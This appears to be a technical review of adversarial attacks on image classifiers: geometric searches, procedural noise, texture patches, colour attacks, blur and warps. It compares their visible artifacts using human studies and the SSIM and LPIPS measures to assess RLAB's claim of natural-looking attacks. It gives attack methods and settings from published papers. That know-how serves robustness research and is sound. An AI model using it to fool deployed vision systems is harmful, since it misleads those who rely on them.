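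Missing content therefore doesn't explain the errors, but the way the corners are filled does affect accuracy. Accuracy dropped significantly when a network trained with black corners was tested with corners filled by mirroring the picture, or the reverse. Some of the errors may thus come from an artificial border that a tilted camera would not produce. Shifts without rotation did less damage. On ImageNet, one random shift lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, and the worst of 25 lowered it by about 16.

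Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised ImageNet accuracy to 52.8%, so the search was useful there for training as well as for revealing the problem.

### Four or five settings: a pattern generator

Procedural noise is a family of formulas that film and game designers use to imitate textures such as wood, marble and clouds. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, added such patterns to photographs. Their more successful version starts from Perlin noise p(a, b), a smooth random surface over the picture, which they combined at several scales and turned into stripes with a sine function:

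S(a, b) = Σₙ p(2ⁿ⁻¹ν₁a, 2ⁿ⁻¹ν₂b) for n = 1 to ω, and G(a, b) = sin(2πν₃S(a, b)).

The attack has only four settings: the frequencies ν₁ and ν₂, the number of scales ω and the stripe frequency ν₃. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/256, or 0.0625. Since the sine wave runs from −1 to 1, cutting it off at this limit leaves nearly every pixel either 0.0625 lighter or 0.0625 darker. On the 299 × 299 images used, the change has an L2 norm of about 32.

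They tested 100 random patterns on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They then used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next setting that looks most promising, again with up to 100 queries per picture. The error rates, in per cent, include pictures that the classifiers mislabelled without any pattern:

| Classifier | Clean picture | Strongest single pattern listed | Worst of 100 random patterns | Bayesian search |
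|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.7 | 58.2 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1 | 48.6 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 19.7 | 42.7 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| The same, trained on attacks from several models | 20.2 | 39.9 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

The patterns cause many errors with hardly any search. When Co and colleagues added the same random pattern to every picture, a fifth of the patterns caused an error rate of at least 48% on Inception v3. Gaussian noise with the same norm would have a sigma of 0.0625. DeiT-S, the vision transformer in the earlier ImageNet-C results, lost less than 7 points at a stronger sigma of 0.08. The comparison is rough because the networks and classes differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a pattern's structure matters much more than its norm.

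The classifiers' labels for the altered pictures support this. Frequent labels included "brain coral", "zebra", "maze", "quilt" and "shower curtain", all things with stripes, ridges or folds. The classifiers seem to have responded to a texture that was actually in the picture.

Bayesian optimisation raised the error rate by less than 2 points over random choice, but it needed only 44 to 59 queries to match 100 random ones. With Gabor noise, a pattern with five settings, it did worse than random choice, reaching 51.3% on Inception v3 while random choice reached 68.1%. On pictures that were originally classified correctly, an attack that could change each pixel separately reached an error rate of 92.9% with an average of 1,180 queries, and Perlin noise reached 75.5% with an average of 38.

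The stripes are grey, so they add no false colours. Their formula is as short as those for blur and noise and has few settings, but that does not guarantee a natural appearance. The stripes are still an artifact, because neither a cat nor a camera produces faint marbling across the whole scene.

### A distribution of noise

A search can also choose the distribution from which the noise comes. Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Network Moments*, look for a normal distribution whose draws fool a network on average. If E_k(μ, σ²) is the expected score of class k after adding noise with mean μ and variance σ², and j is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the search solves

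minimise max_{k≠j} E_k(μ, σ²) − E_j(μ, σ²) over μ and σ, subject to 0 < σ² ≤ 2 and −β ≤ μᵢ ≤ β.

A negative result means that j has the highest expected score. To compute the expected scores without drawing thousands of samples, they approximate most of the network as linear and use an exact formula for the rest. The network's basic non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input z is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the average output is

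E[max(z, 0)] = m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where φ is the bell curve and Φ, as before, its cumulative probability.

In examples with MNIST digits and the small network LeNet, at least nine of ten draws from the resulting distribution received the label the attacker wanted. Alfadly and colleagues say this goes against the common belief that Gaussian noise is too simple to be adversarial.

On a scale of 255 steps, sigma could not exceed 1.4 steps, but the mean could shift each pixel by up to 30 steps in either direction. The mean, which is zero in ordinary Gaussian noise, consists here of 784 separately chosen numbers, one for each pixel of the digit. It is therefore a computed perturbation in its own right, and the Gaussian part adds only slight random variation to it.

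In a second version, they fix σ at 1 and look for a mean that changes few pixels and varies smoothly between neighbours:

minimise ‖μ‖₁ + TV(μ), subject to E_y(μ, 1) − max_{k≠y} E_k(μ, 1) ≤ −γ.

Here ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, TV measures how much the changes vary between neighbouring pixels, and γ sets how confident the classifier must be in the wrong label. They tested a version with chosen target labels on 70 photographs of faces, using a variant of AlexNet that recognised seven emotions with 64% accuracy. The success rate averaged 91% over the 42 pairs of true and target emotions.

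The smooth changes are easier to interpret than scattered ones. In one example, smooth changes to the upper left of a 3 made it look more like a 9, and the network labelled it a 9. Alfadly and colleagues count this as evidence that the noise makes perceptual sense. But if people also begin to see a 9, the network's label is no longer clearly a mistake.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) gives the search less control over each picture. Its starting point is training with ordinary Gaussian noise, which chooses the classifier f to minimise its average loss L:

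min_f E_{(x,y)} E_{δ∼N(0,σ²)} L(f(x + δ), y).

The method treats sigma as a setting to tune and adds noise to only half of the training pictures, so that the classifier stays accurate on clean ones. Adversarial noise training then replaces the normal distribution with a distribution q, which a second network, the generator, learns in order to raise the classifier's loss:

min_f max_q E_{(x,y)} E_{δ∼q} L(f(x + δ), y).

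The noise must be uncorrelated between pixel positions, so the generator can't draw part of a digit as *Network Moments* does. It can learn which kind of noise harms the classifier most, but it doesn't select a noise sample to suit a particular photograph. The method is a defence, meant to produce a robust classifier rather than a high attack success rate.

### Blur kernels and warps with many settings

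The most recent of these tests come from Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, who used a strong white-box version of PGD to optimise three kinds of distortion:

- A blur kernel, the grid of weights with which a blur averages neighbouring pixels. The attack chose 25 weights for small pictures and 225 for ImageNet.
- A patch in the centre of the picture, with freely chosen pixel values. It measured 7 × 7 pixels on small pictures and 50 × 50 on ImageNet.
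- A warp, which moves every pixel separately. The limit was 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for the other two sets, and a smoothing step made neighbouring pixels move together.

They also ran an ordinary attack on pixel values, with L-infinity limits of 24, 8 and 4 steps out of 255. The accuracy of undefended classifiers on 512 pictures from each set, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
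|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 96.7 | 75.8 |
| Blur kernel | 57.4 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Patch | 13.7 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Warp | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel values | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The warp was as effective as the attack on pixel values. It would have about 100,000 settings on a 224 × 224 picture, where a movement of 1.2 pixels is about half a per cent of the width. Few viewers would probably notice such a small, smooth shift, although Nan and colleagues did not test this.

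The blur results are harder to interpret because the paper gives no accuracy for the blur the search started from. On the small pictures, this was an even average over 5 × 5 pixels, in which every weight is 0.04, and the search could change each weight by 0.025. The starting blur is already strong for a picture 32 pixels wide, so it is unclear how much of the 87-point loss on CIFAR-10 the search caused.

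On ImageNet, the starting weights were 1/225, or 0.0044, but the limit on the change was still 0.025. The stated limit allows negative weights and doesn't require the weights to add up to 1. So although the attack is named after a natural distortion, the search could produce filters that exaggerate edges or change the brightness, which an out-of-focus lens doesn't do.

The paper's proposed defence assumes that the distortion is a blur and estimates the clean picture and the blur kernel together. It raised accuracy under the blur attack to 86.9% on traffic signs and 66.4% on CIFAR-10, so the blurred pictures in those two datasets often still contained enough information to identify the correct label. On ImageNet, accuracy reached only 21.5%.

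### How much the search adds

One random rotation and shift accounts for 28% of the accuracy that the full grid search removed on ImageNet, 35% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on MNIST, and the search accounts for the rest. For hue shifts, the first random try accounts for roughly 15% of the successes. The share is higher for Perlin noise. The strongest single pattern accounts for 46% to 62% of the increase in error, depending on the classifier, though choosing that pattern was itself a mild search.

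In these cases, most of the search's effect comes from trying repeatedly. Ten random tries produced 63% of the full loss from rotation and shift on ImageNet and 81% on CIFAR-10. More sophisticated methods added little when there were only a few settings, but they become essential for warps or for RLAB's thousands of patches, where random guessing would almost never find a good combination of settings.

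These shares apply to large distortions, such as a rotation, a hue shift or a pattern of stripes, whose norm is usually many times RLAB's mean of 2.48. For noise as faint as RLAB's, the distortion's own share is probably close to zero.

The number of settings doesn't reliably indicate how natural the result looks. A warp with 100,000 settings can be almost invisible, and changing only two settings can produce a purple frog. But searching over a few settings for the whole picture has an advantage, because the same distortion could have produced any picture the search finds by chance. If the distortion is realistic, each error could therefore occur without an attacker. When the search sets each pixel or patch separately, chance would practically never produce the same picture.

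## The visible artifacts that attacks leave, and their causes

The visible artifacts an attack leaves on an image depend largely on the unit it changes. Some algorithms change single values, while others change squares, pasted textures or whole regions of colour. The norm of the perturbation is a poor predictor of which of these a viewer will see.

### Coloured stripes and squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe two versions of their attack, which leave different patterns.

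The version with an L-infinity limit ε starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers red, green and blue by ε, choosing the direction for each at random. Of the eight possible combinations, two (all up and all down) only lighten or darken the stripe. The other six tint it red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow, so about three-quarters of the stripes are tinted. The program then picks a square at random, raises or lowers each colour channel across the whole square, again in random directions, and keeps the change if the correct label's score falls relative to the highest score among the other labels. On a 224-pixel picture, the first squares are 50 pixels wide. In a search of 10,000 queries, the last ones are about 3 pixels wide.

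With the usual limit of 0.05, each channel value changes by about 13 steps out of 255. Where two neighbouring stripes or squares shift the same channel in opposite directions, they create an edge of about 25 steps in that channel. This edge is easy to see against a clear sky but much harder to see in grass.

These shapes make the attack efficient. Many classifiers begin by sliding small grids of weights over the picture, and among shapes of equal area, a square completely covers such a grid at the most positions. In a test on ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average when it changed squares, with one direction of change per channel. It needed 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, with a separate random direction for every value. The scattered pattern is close to grain, so an attack restricted to grain loses this advantage.

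The version with an L2 limit, which is 5 on ImageNet, starts from a 5 × 5 grid of tiles and has no stripes. The change in each tile has two peaks of opposite sign and falls to less than 40% of its peak value one pixel away. If one half of a tile turns reddish, the other half shifts towards cyan. By the published formula, the peaks on a 224-pixel picture start at about 0.18, or 46 steps. The program then repeatedly erases the change in one random window and uses the freed norm in another. This should leave coloured spots of uneven strength.

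### Pasted texture

*PatchAttack* has no norm limit. Its textured version replaces small squares of the photograph with synthetic texture that classifiers associate with another class.

To make the textures, its developers used a network called VGG-19 to find the parts of ImageNet training pictures that mattered most to the label. They calculated which visual features occur together in those parts and sorted the results into 30 groups per class. For each group, they adjusted random noise until it had the same feature correlations, which produced a dictionary of 30,000 textures. For every patch, the agent chooses a position in the photograph, one of the target class's textures and the part of that texture to copy. In the example pictures, a patch fills 4% of the area, or about 45 × 45 pixels in a 224 × 224 picture.

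A patch like this is visible on almost any surface because it has straight edges, hides whatever was behind it, and has a texture that doesn't match its surroundings. That texture also makes the targeted attack work. Plain grey patches hide part of the object too, but they add no evidence for another class, and the developers found them too weak to produce a chosen wrong label.

An attacker can also spread texture over the whole picture. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, adjust a photograph until its texture resembles another's. The added texture was clearly visible when they chose the other photograph at random, but much less visible when they used the target-class picture most similar to the original. They also had to limit the number of steps, because the method otherwise turns photographs into something like paintings.

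### The pictures in the 2023 comparison

Sarkar and colleagues compare RLAB with both attacks in one figure. They point out red and green on the cougar, which is credible because the L2 version of *Square Attack* could be expected to produce those colors. They exaggerated the distortions without explaining how, so it is less clear how much of the color a viewer would notice at true strength.

Exaggerating a perturbation for display can change its colours. In one figure, for instance, *Smooth adversarial examples* stretches each colour channel separately to the full range from 0 to 1, so a channel that hardly changed can look as strong as one that changed a lot.

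The chosen pictures also seem atypical. *Square Attack* needed 1,679 queries for the cougar, about four times the average Sarkar and colleagues list for that attack. The patch attack needed 22,500 queries for its picture, compared with a listed average of 983.

The patch attack's L2 norm of 191 is harder to explain. According to its developers, *PatchAttack* changes only 3% of a picture on average when any wrong label counts as success. A patch of that size on a 224 × 224 picture with values from 0 to 1 can't have a norm above 67, even if it turns pure black into pure white. A norm of 191 would require changing at least 24% of the picture. The example may be an extreme case, or Sarkar and colleagues may have measured it on another scale, since *PatchAttack* works with normalised pixel values, which usually make norms several times larger. Their reference for "Patch Attack" doesn't settle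 the question because it leads to the paper on LeBA, a different attack.

A pasted square still looks unnatural, but the comparison shows only that RLAB's picture looked better than two rather unusual results of other attacks.

### Fine grain on smooth surfaces

The gradient-sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, produces grain because it ignores the size of the gradient. The classifier may be a thousand times more sensitive to a change in a dog's eye than in the sky behind it, but the method moves both by the same amount. Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, give the repeated form that Kurakin and colleagues introduced:

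x_N = C(x_{N−1} + δ · sign(∇J)),

where δ is the step size and C cuts each value back to within ε of the original. After enough steps, many values lie at or near the limit, in the sky as well as on the dog. The direction often differs between neighbouring values, so the pattern can be as fine as the pixel grid.

This grain is easier to see in smooth areas than in detailed ones. In a hedge, neighbouring pixels may already differ by tens of steps, which makes a change of 8 steps hard to see, an effect vision scientists call masking. In a clear sky or on evenly lit skin, neighbours may differ by only a step or two, so the grain becomes the strongest detail there. Because the method treats red, green and blue separately, the grain in a blue sky can include pink and green points.

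Some variants replace one artifact with another. Translation-invariant attacks average the gradient over a neighbourhood before taking its sign. Neighbouring pixels then tend to change in the same direction, which should turn grain into blotches. *SparseFool* changes as few pixels as it can, but by large amounts, which leaves isolated points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues consider both noticeable in their example pictures, even though the perturbations were minimal by the attacks' own measures.

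*Smooth adversarial examples* describes a remedy that makes the perturbation about as smooth as the photograph at each point. It can add only gradual shading to the sky, but it can add fine detail to the hedge. In an example on Inception v3, the smooth perturbation had a larger norm than that of the unmodified standard attack, yet the caption calls it "totally invisible", even under magnification. Pictures with large flat areas need stronger distortion, because smoothness leaves the attacker fewer ways to change them. A picture with flat stripes needed one of the strongest distortions in the ImageNet tests.

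### False colours and bleeding

Colour attacks can avoid grain by changing large areas evenly. The next three attacks use the Lab colour system, in which L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. If an attack changes only a and b, shapes and shading largely survive, but an object can get a colour it never has, or a colour can stop in the wrong place.

Bhattad and colleagues built such an attack, cAdv, on a colourisation network, which adds plausible colours to black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of the picture, some coloured hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attack keeps the lightness and adjusts the hints h and the mask M:

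minimise J(F(C(L, h, M)), t) over h and M,

where C is the colourisation network, F the classifier, t the wrong label that the attacker wants and J the classifier's error with respect to t. The network recolours the whole picture after each adjustment. Because it learned from real photographs, its colours are usually smooth and tend to stop at the edges of objects.

To keep the result believable, the attack limits changes where an object's colour is unambiguous. The colourisation network estimates a probability q for each possible colour of a pixel, and the entropy of these estimates,

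H = −Σ q log q,

measures how unsure it is. Entropy is low for a road, which is nearly always grey, and high for an umbrella. The program sorts the picture's colours into eight clusters and starts with 50 hints that give the true colours in the four clusters of lowest entropy. The road then tends to stay grey while the umbrella can change. More hints are not always better. With 500, the colours often became unrealistic, which the authors attribute to the difficulty of matching so many true colours and fooling the classifier at the same time.

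Another version of the attack changed the colourisation network's own parameters, without any hints. This removed most of the restraint on the colours. To make the classifier label a car as a tench, a kind of fish, the attack turned the road blue. When the target was a golf cart, it gave the whole picture a green tint. The false colours came from the target class's typical surroundings.

Every version of cAdv produced some areas where the colour changed but the lightness did not. In ordinary photographs, most colour changes occur at an edge that is also visible in lightness, so a colour that ends in the middle of a surface looks odd. When a colour runs past the edge of an object, it is called colour bleeding. A colourisation network is most likely to cause bleeding where the edge is faint in black and white. For example, if a red car and the green hedge behind it are equally bright, the lightness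 alone gives little sign of where the car ends.

*ColorFool* gets its boundaries from a segmentation program, which divides the picture into regions such as sky, wall and person. The attack leaves people unchanged and shifts all the pixels of any other region by the same amounts in the a and b colour channels. The shifts start small and grow with each failed attempt. At full strength, vegetation stays between green and yellow, sky and water stay between green and blue, and other regions can take any colour.

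Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues chose the protected regions because viewers would notice unusual colours there. The list does not include animals or fruit, so the attack can produce a purple dog. The rule for skies would also push a red sunset towards blue or green. Mistakes by the segmentation program cause a different fault. If the program counts a strip of wall as part of a tree, the strip gets the tree's new colour, with a sharp border where it meets the rest of the wall.

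Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, avoid such borders by applying a single colour mapping to the whole picture:

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′.

In this formula, x is the three Lab values of one pixel, μ is the average colour of the picture, μ′ is the new average and T is a 3 × 3 matrix. The program derives μ′ and T from a library with 20 real colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object. It draws one distribution for each kind of object in the picture and weights it by the area the object fills. It tries 50 such combinations on a substitute model, keeps the most effective, then changes each entry of T by up to 0.2 to strengthen the attack. It repeats this process ten times and uses the best result.

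The mapping always gives pixels of the same colour the same new colour. It therefore can't draw a border across an evenly coloured surface or spread one object's colour into the next. It also can't recolour two objects of the same colour differently. If a face and a wooden door have the same shade, a new colour that suits the door will also appear on the face.

Yuan and colleagues compared example pictures from several colour attacks. They found that cAdv produced patches of odd colour, *ColorFool* distorted colours in the regions it leaves unprotected, and the hue shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran distorted the whole picture. They write that their own competing attack preserved the details. They are hardly neutral, but the faults they describe are what one would expect from the algorithms.

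### What noise, blur, brightness and dead pixels leave

RLAB does not calculate new colours or textures, so its artifacts come from the four filters and the borders of the patches. With patches of 2 × 2 pixels and the group's preferred settings, a viewer can expect the following:

| Distortion | Result in one patch | Easiest to see on | Hardest to see on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Random speckle, often coloured | Sky, skin | Grass, fur |
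| Gaussian blur | A soft spot | Sharp edges, fine lines | Even surfaces |
| Brightness, −0.1 | A small dark block | Light, even surfaces | Black or busy areas |
| Dead pixels | Missing points, shown in black | Bright surfaces | Dark areas |

Gaussian noise adds false colours if each colour channel receives its own random numbers. A pixel's colour can change in three independent directions, and only one of them, an equal change to red, green and blue, preserves the balance between the channels. The other two add false colour, and on average they account for two-thirds of the noise's squared norm. The random directions in *Square Attack* produce the same fraction, so by this measure Gaussian noise is as colourful as that attack, whose reds and greens Sarkar and colleagues object to.

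The coloured areas differ in size. From a normal distance, the eye blends neighbouring specks, so the pinks and greens mostly cancel in a large area of grain, but less so in a patch of only four pixels. With RLAB's sigma of about 0.07, the patch's average value in each channel still shifts by around 9 steps, tinting it faintly. The program also applies one mask to as many as nine patches in a single step, so the same coloured speck can appear in several places. This assumes separate random numbers for each channel, which the published formula doesn't specify.

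Blur moves colour across edges. At the group's setting of s = 1, a pixel beside a straight edge takes about 30% of its new colour from the other side, and the next pixel away from the edge takes about 6%. Where a red car meets a grey road, blurring mixes some red into the road and some grey into the car. The effect is tiny, and any slightly unfocused lens produces it along the whole edge. When the blur affects only a few squares, the edge can look chipped.

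The brightness filter doesn't change hue except where clipping affects very dark pixels. RLAB's mean norm of 3.93 for this filter corresponds to about 130 dark blocks if the program darkens each one once. On a white wall, these blocks, each 25 steps darker than its surroundings, would look like dirt on the picture.

The closest natural equivalent of RLAB's patches of blur or darkness is the marks that raindrops or dust on the lens can leave in a photograph. Those marks are broad with gradual edges because the lens surface is far out of focus, whereas RLAB's patches are two pixels wide with a sharp border on every side.

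Even the dead pixels don't match the real fault closely. Most cameras place a red, green or blue filter over each sensor element and fill in the other two colours from its neighbours, so a single dead element tends to leave a small coloured spot rather than a black point. Pictures also shrink considerably before they reach a classifier. Reducing a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 merges about 320 pixels into each new one, which would make one dead element almost invisible. A completely black pixel in the small picture would need a whole block of dead elements. The black points also resemble the sparse, strong changes that Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call noticeable.

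Larger patches make the borders more obvious. With the 8 × 8 patches of the 2024 benchmark paper, the mean norm of 17.52 would correspond to noise in about 320 of the 784 patches if no patch received more than one layer, making the picture a patchwork of clean and grainy squares. Heavy JPEG compression can produce visible blocks of the same size, but it doesn't add random grain to some blocks and leave their neighbours clean.

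### How much of the claim holds

RLAB's pictures lack some artifacts because none of its four filters can paste in another object's texture, give a dog a new colour or use the classifier's gradient to compute a separate change for every value.

Gaussian noise has no preferred hue, so large areas of false colour are unlikely. They can still occur, because the search chooses patches by their effect on the classifier. If the classifier is sensitive to red in one part of the picture, the program may add reddish masks to several neighbouring patches there. The reward doesn't discourage this, because it includes the norm and the class probabilities but not colour.

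The abstract's claim that the attacks avoid "unnatural artifacts or color bleeds" is therefore most defensible for Gaussian noise in 2 × 2 patches on fur, leaves or other detailed surfaces, where a viewer would probably overlook the noise. On a plain background, the same patches may show as isolated specks. Taken literally, the claim is wrong for blur at the edge between two colours. It is also wrong for noise in 8 × 8 patches wherever the block pattern is visible, because neither the scene nor an ordinary camera would produce that pattern.

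## What people see: human studies and image-quality measures

Only viewers can settle whether RLAB's specks make a photograph look unnatural. Researchers have given viewers three kinds of task. In a noticing task, people say whether two pictures differ. In a realism task, they say which picture looks like a genuine photograph. In a naming task, they say what the picture shows. A result from one task does not carry over to another. For example, people can name a purple frog even though it looks unrealistic, and they easily notice the grain in a photograph taken in a dark room even though it looks real.

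Norm limits are meant to keep people from noticing a perturbation, while the definition of an adversarial perturbation depends only on whether people can still name what the image shows. The claim that RLAB avoids unnatural artifacts is about realism, so studies of whether people notice a change or can name the object provide only indirect evidence about it.

### Why a small norm is not enough

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined the assumption behind norm limits. "Lp norm" is the general name for the family

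‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

which includes the L2 norm and, as p grows without limit, the L-infinity norm. Researchers also count the number of changed pixels and call it the L0 norm.

Two pictures can look alike without a small norm between them, as slight rotations and shifts show. In two CIFAR-10 examples that Sharif and colleagues take from Engstrom's group, a dog and a horse each look much the same after the change. Yet in each picture at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, one of them by 0.87 or more, and the L2 norm of the difference is at least 15.8.

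A small norm would be sufficient if pictures with a small norm between them always looked alike. To test this, the researchers recruited 399 people in the United States for a naming task. Each person saw 25 pictures and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered pictures. A second saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a neural network. A third saw pictures altered by a similar amount, but in a way meant to mislead people as well. The share of correct answers, in per cent, was:

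| Pictures and size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

For the digits in the last column, a member of the team edited each picture by hand, changing about 35 pixels on average, which is enough to turn one digit into another. People were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as others were in their right ones. For CIFAR-10, a program made both altered versions, steering one towards high structural similarity to the original (a measure explained below) and the other towards low similarity. The two versions had the same norm, but people named the objects far less often in the low-similarity version.

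The limits in this experiment were high. An L2 norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 picture means a typical change of 28 steps out of 255, whereas RLAB needed a mean norm of only 1.3 on pictures of that size. Sharif and colleagues accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits. They also call the pictures in the middle column "imperceptible", but a naming task can't establish that, because people can see speckles in a picture and still recognise the truck in it.

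In the experiment, two perturbations of equal norm had very different effects on people. So we can't tell from the norms alone, a mean of 2.48 for RLAB and 5 for *Square Attack*, whether RLAB's pictures look better or worse.

### Which picture looks real

Bhattad and colleagues ran a realism test on their recolouring attack, cAdv, and on tAdv, which adds texture from another photograph. They recruited 598 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Workers saw an attacked picture and an unaltered one together for three seconds, then chose the more realistic one. The score is the share of trials in which workers chose the attacked picture, so 0.5 means they could not tell the difference.

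The most realistic version of cAdv scored 0.476 and the mildest version of tAdv scored 0.433. The authors conclude that workers had a hard time telling attacked pictures from real ones. This is fair because the scores are close to 0.5, but the differences are probably not due to chance. With 600 pairs per attack and at least ten workers per pair, chance alone would rarely move a score more than 0.013 from 0.5, although the true margin is somewhat wider because the same workers answered repeatedly.

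Two ordinary norm-bounded attacks did better than either, scoring 0.497 and 0.506 with a largest change to any value that averaged about 0.05. One of them was the repeated gradient-sign method of Kurakin's group, which leaves fine grain. Its score fell to 0.355 when Bhattad and colleagues let the largest change grow to 0.21, and to 0.332 at 0.347. The best version of cAdv still scored 0.476 with an even larger maximum change of 0.425, so for large perturbations, smooth colour looked much more real than grain.

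These results do not support the idea that norm-bounded attacks inherently look unnatural at the usual limits. Several of RLAB's rivals also use the 0.05 limit. However, Bhattad and colleagues did not test *Square Attack*, which uses that full allowance for coloured stripes and squares instead of fine grain.

Another problem is that many pairs probably showed two different scenes, since the researchers made 600 pairs per attack from 200 attacked pictures and the 200 originals. The results by class also suggest this. Under the gradient-sign attack, workers chose attacked pictures 75% of the time in the merganser class (a kind of duck) and 27% of the time in the photocopier class, and the other attacks had similar highs and lows. If each attacked picture had appeared beside its own original, the 75% would mean that workers found altered ducks more convincing than unaltered ones. More likely,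 they preferred pictures of ducks to pictures of photocopiers. Such preferences even out in the average, but they can hide small differences in realism and pull every score towards 0.5.

### Which changes people notice

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested whether people notice changes to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other picture for a second, then answered "same" or "different". The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. On additional pairs that showed the same picture twice, workers answered "different" 4.1% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate.

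The researchers ran each attack at three limits. The share of pairs that workers called different, in per cent, was:

| What the attack changes | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| Pixel values, L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG's frequency values | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| Position of pixels (a warp) | 8 | 17 | 37 |
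| Colours | 14 | 42 | 75 |

The L2 limits in the table are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues state them as 600, 1,200 and 2,400, for pixel values from 0 to 255. The two lower limits are almost the same as RLAB's mean norm of 2.48 and its highest of 4.74, respectively. Ordinary L2 attacks of that size are already hard to notice. Workers reported a difference only 4 to 8 percentage points more often than for identical pictures, so RLAB could hardly do much better in this kind of test.

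RLAB could do worse than an ordinary L2 attack, which can spread its norm over the whole picture. RLAB seems to concentrate its norm in about a hundred small patches, where a typical value changes by 18 steps. It is hard to guess whether a viewer would notice these specks within a second, and the study didn't test RLAB, any other sparse attack, random noise or blur. The task was also fairly lenient towards the attacks, because people find smaller differences when they can switch back and forth between two pictures or look for longer.

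Recolouring was the easiest change to notice at every limit, but Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack scored close to 0.5 for realism. The two colour attacks differ, so the comparison is not strict, but the results are compatible. Someone shown only a blue umbrella has no reason to doubt it, even if they would notice the change after seeing the original red one.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Human studies take time, so researchers often use a formula in place of viewers. SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of two pictures within small windows and gives 1 for identical pictures. For one window, with m and m′ as the two averages, v and v′ as the variances and c as the covariance,

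SSIM = (2mm′ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((m² + m′² + k₁)(v + v′ + k₂)).

The constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1.

SSIM gives very different results for noise and brightness changes. Gaussian noise with RLAB's sigma of 0.071 reduces SSIM to about 0.15 on an even grey surface, which has no pattern to mask the noise. In a detailed area whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise leaves SSIM at about 0.94. This matches the observation that grain is easier to see in a sky than in a hedge. Darkening the grey surface by 0.1 leaves SSIM at 0.98, although this change has a larger L2 norm than the noise over a whole picture.

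SSIM is still a poor substitute for human judgment. In one example from Sharif and colleagues, pictures of two different animals have an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it have an SSIM of 0.77. In another, swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gives an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise instead gives 0.87. The slightly rotated horse from the earlier example scores 0.36. Ranking attacks by SSIM would therefore penalize noise, and could rate a picture of a different person as closer to the original than a noisy copy.

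LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures in its internal layers. If φ(x) is the list of those responses, scaled so that no layer dominates, the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

A value of 0 means that the network responds identically. The original version also weights the responses to fit a set of human judgements.

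Laidlaw and colleagues compared L2, SSIM and several versions of LPIPS with people's answers in their noticing task. Of the networks used for LPIPS, AlexNet gave the highest correlation, 0.94. LPIPS based on an untrained network with random parameters also matched people's answers better than L2 did.

The correlation of 0.94 is based on averages for seven attacks at three limits each, or 21 points, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts what people will notice in a single photograph. Raising an attack's limit also increases both LPIPS and the visibility of the change, which by itself creates some correlation. Two of the seven attacks limited LPIPS directly, but they were not equally hard to see at the same limit, though the less visible one may not have reached it. At a limit of 0.5, workers noticed one attack in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%. At a limit of 1, the figures were 25%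 and 45%.

Brightness is a clear case where LPIPS fails to measure what people notice. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, wanted to detect altered copies of known images. They halved the brightness of a photograph, which changed its pixel values by 50.18% in total. The LPIPS score was only 0.1271, and their rule of thumb is that two pictures are similar if the score is below 0.2. They judged the result to be visibly "quite bad" in quality, though this is their own opinion rather than a finding from a viewer study.

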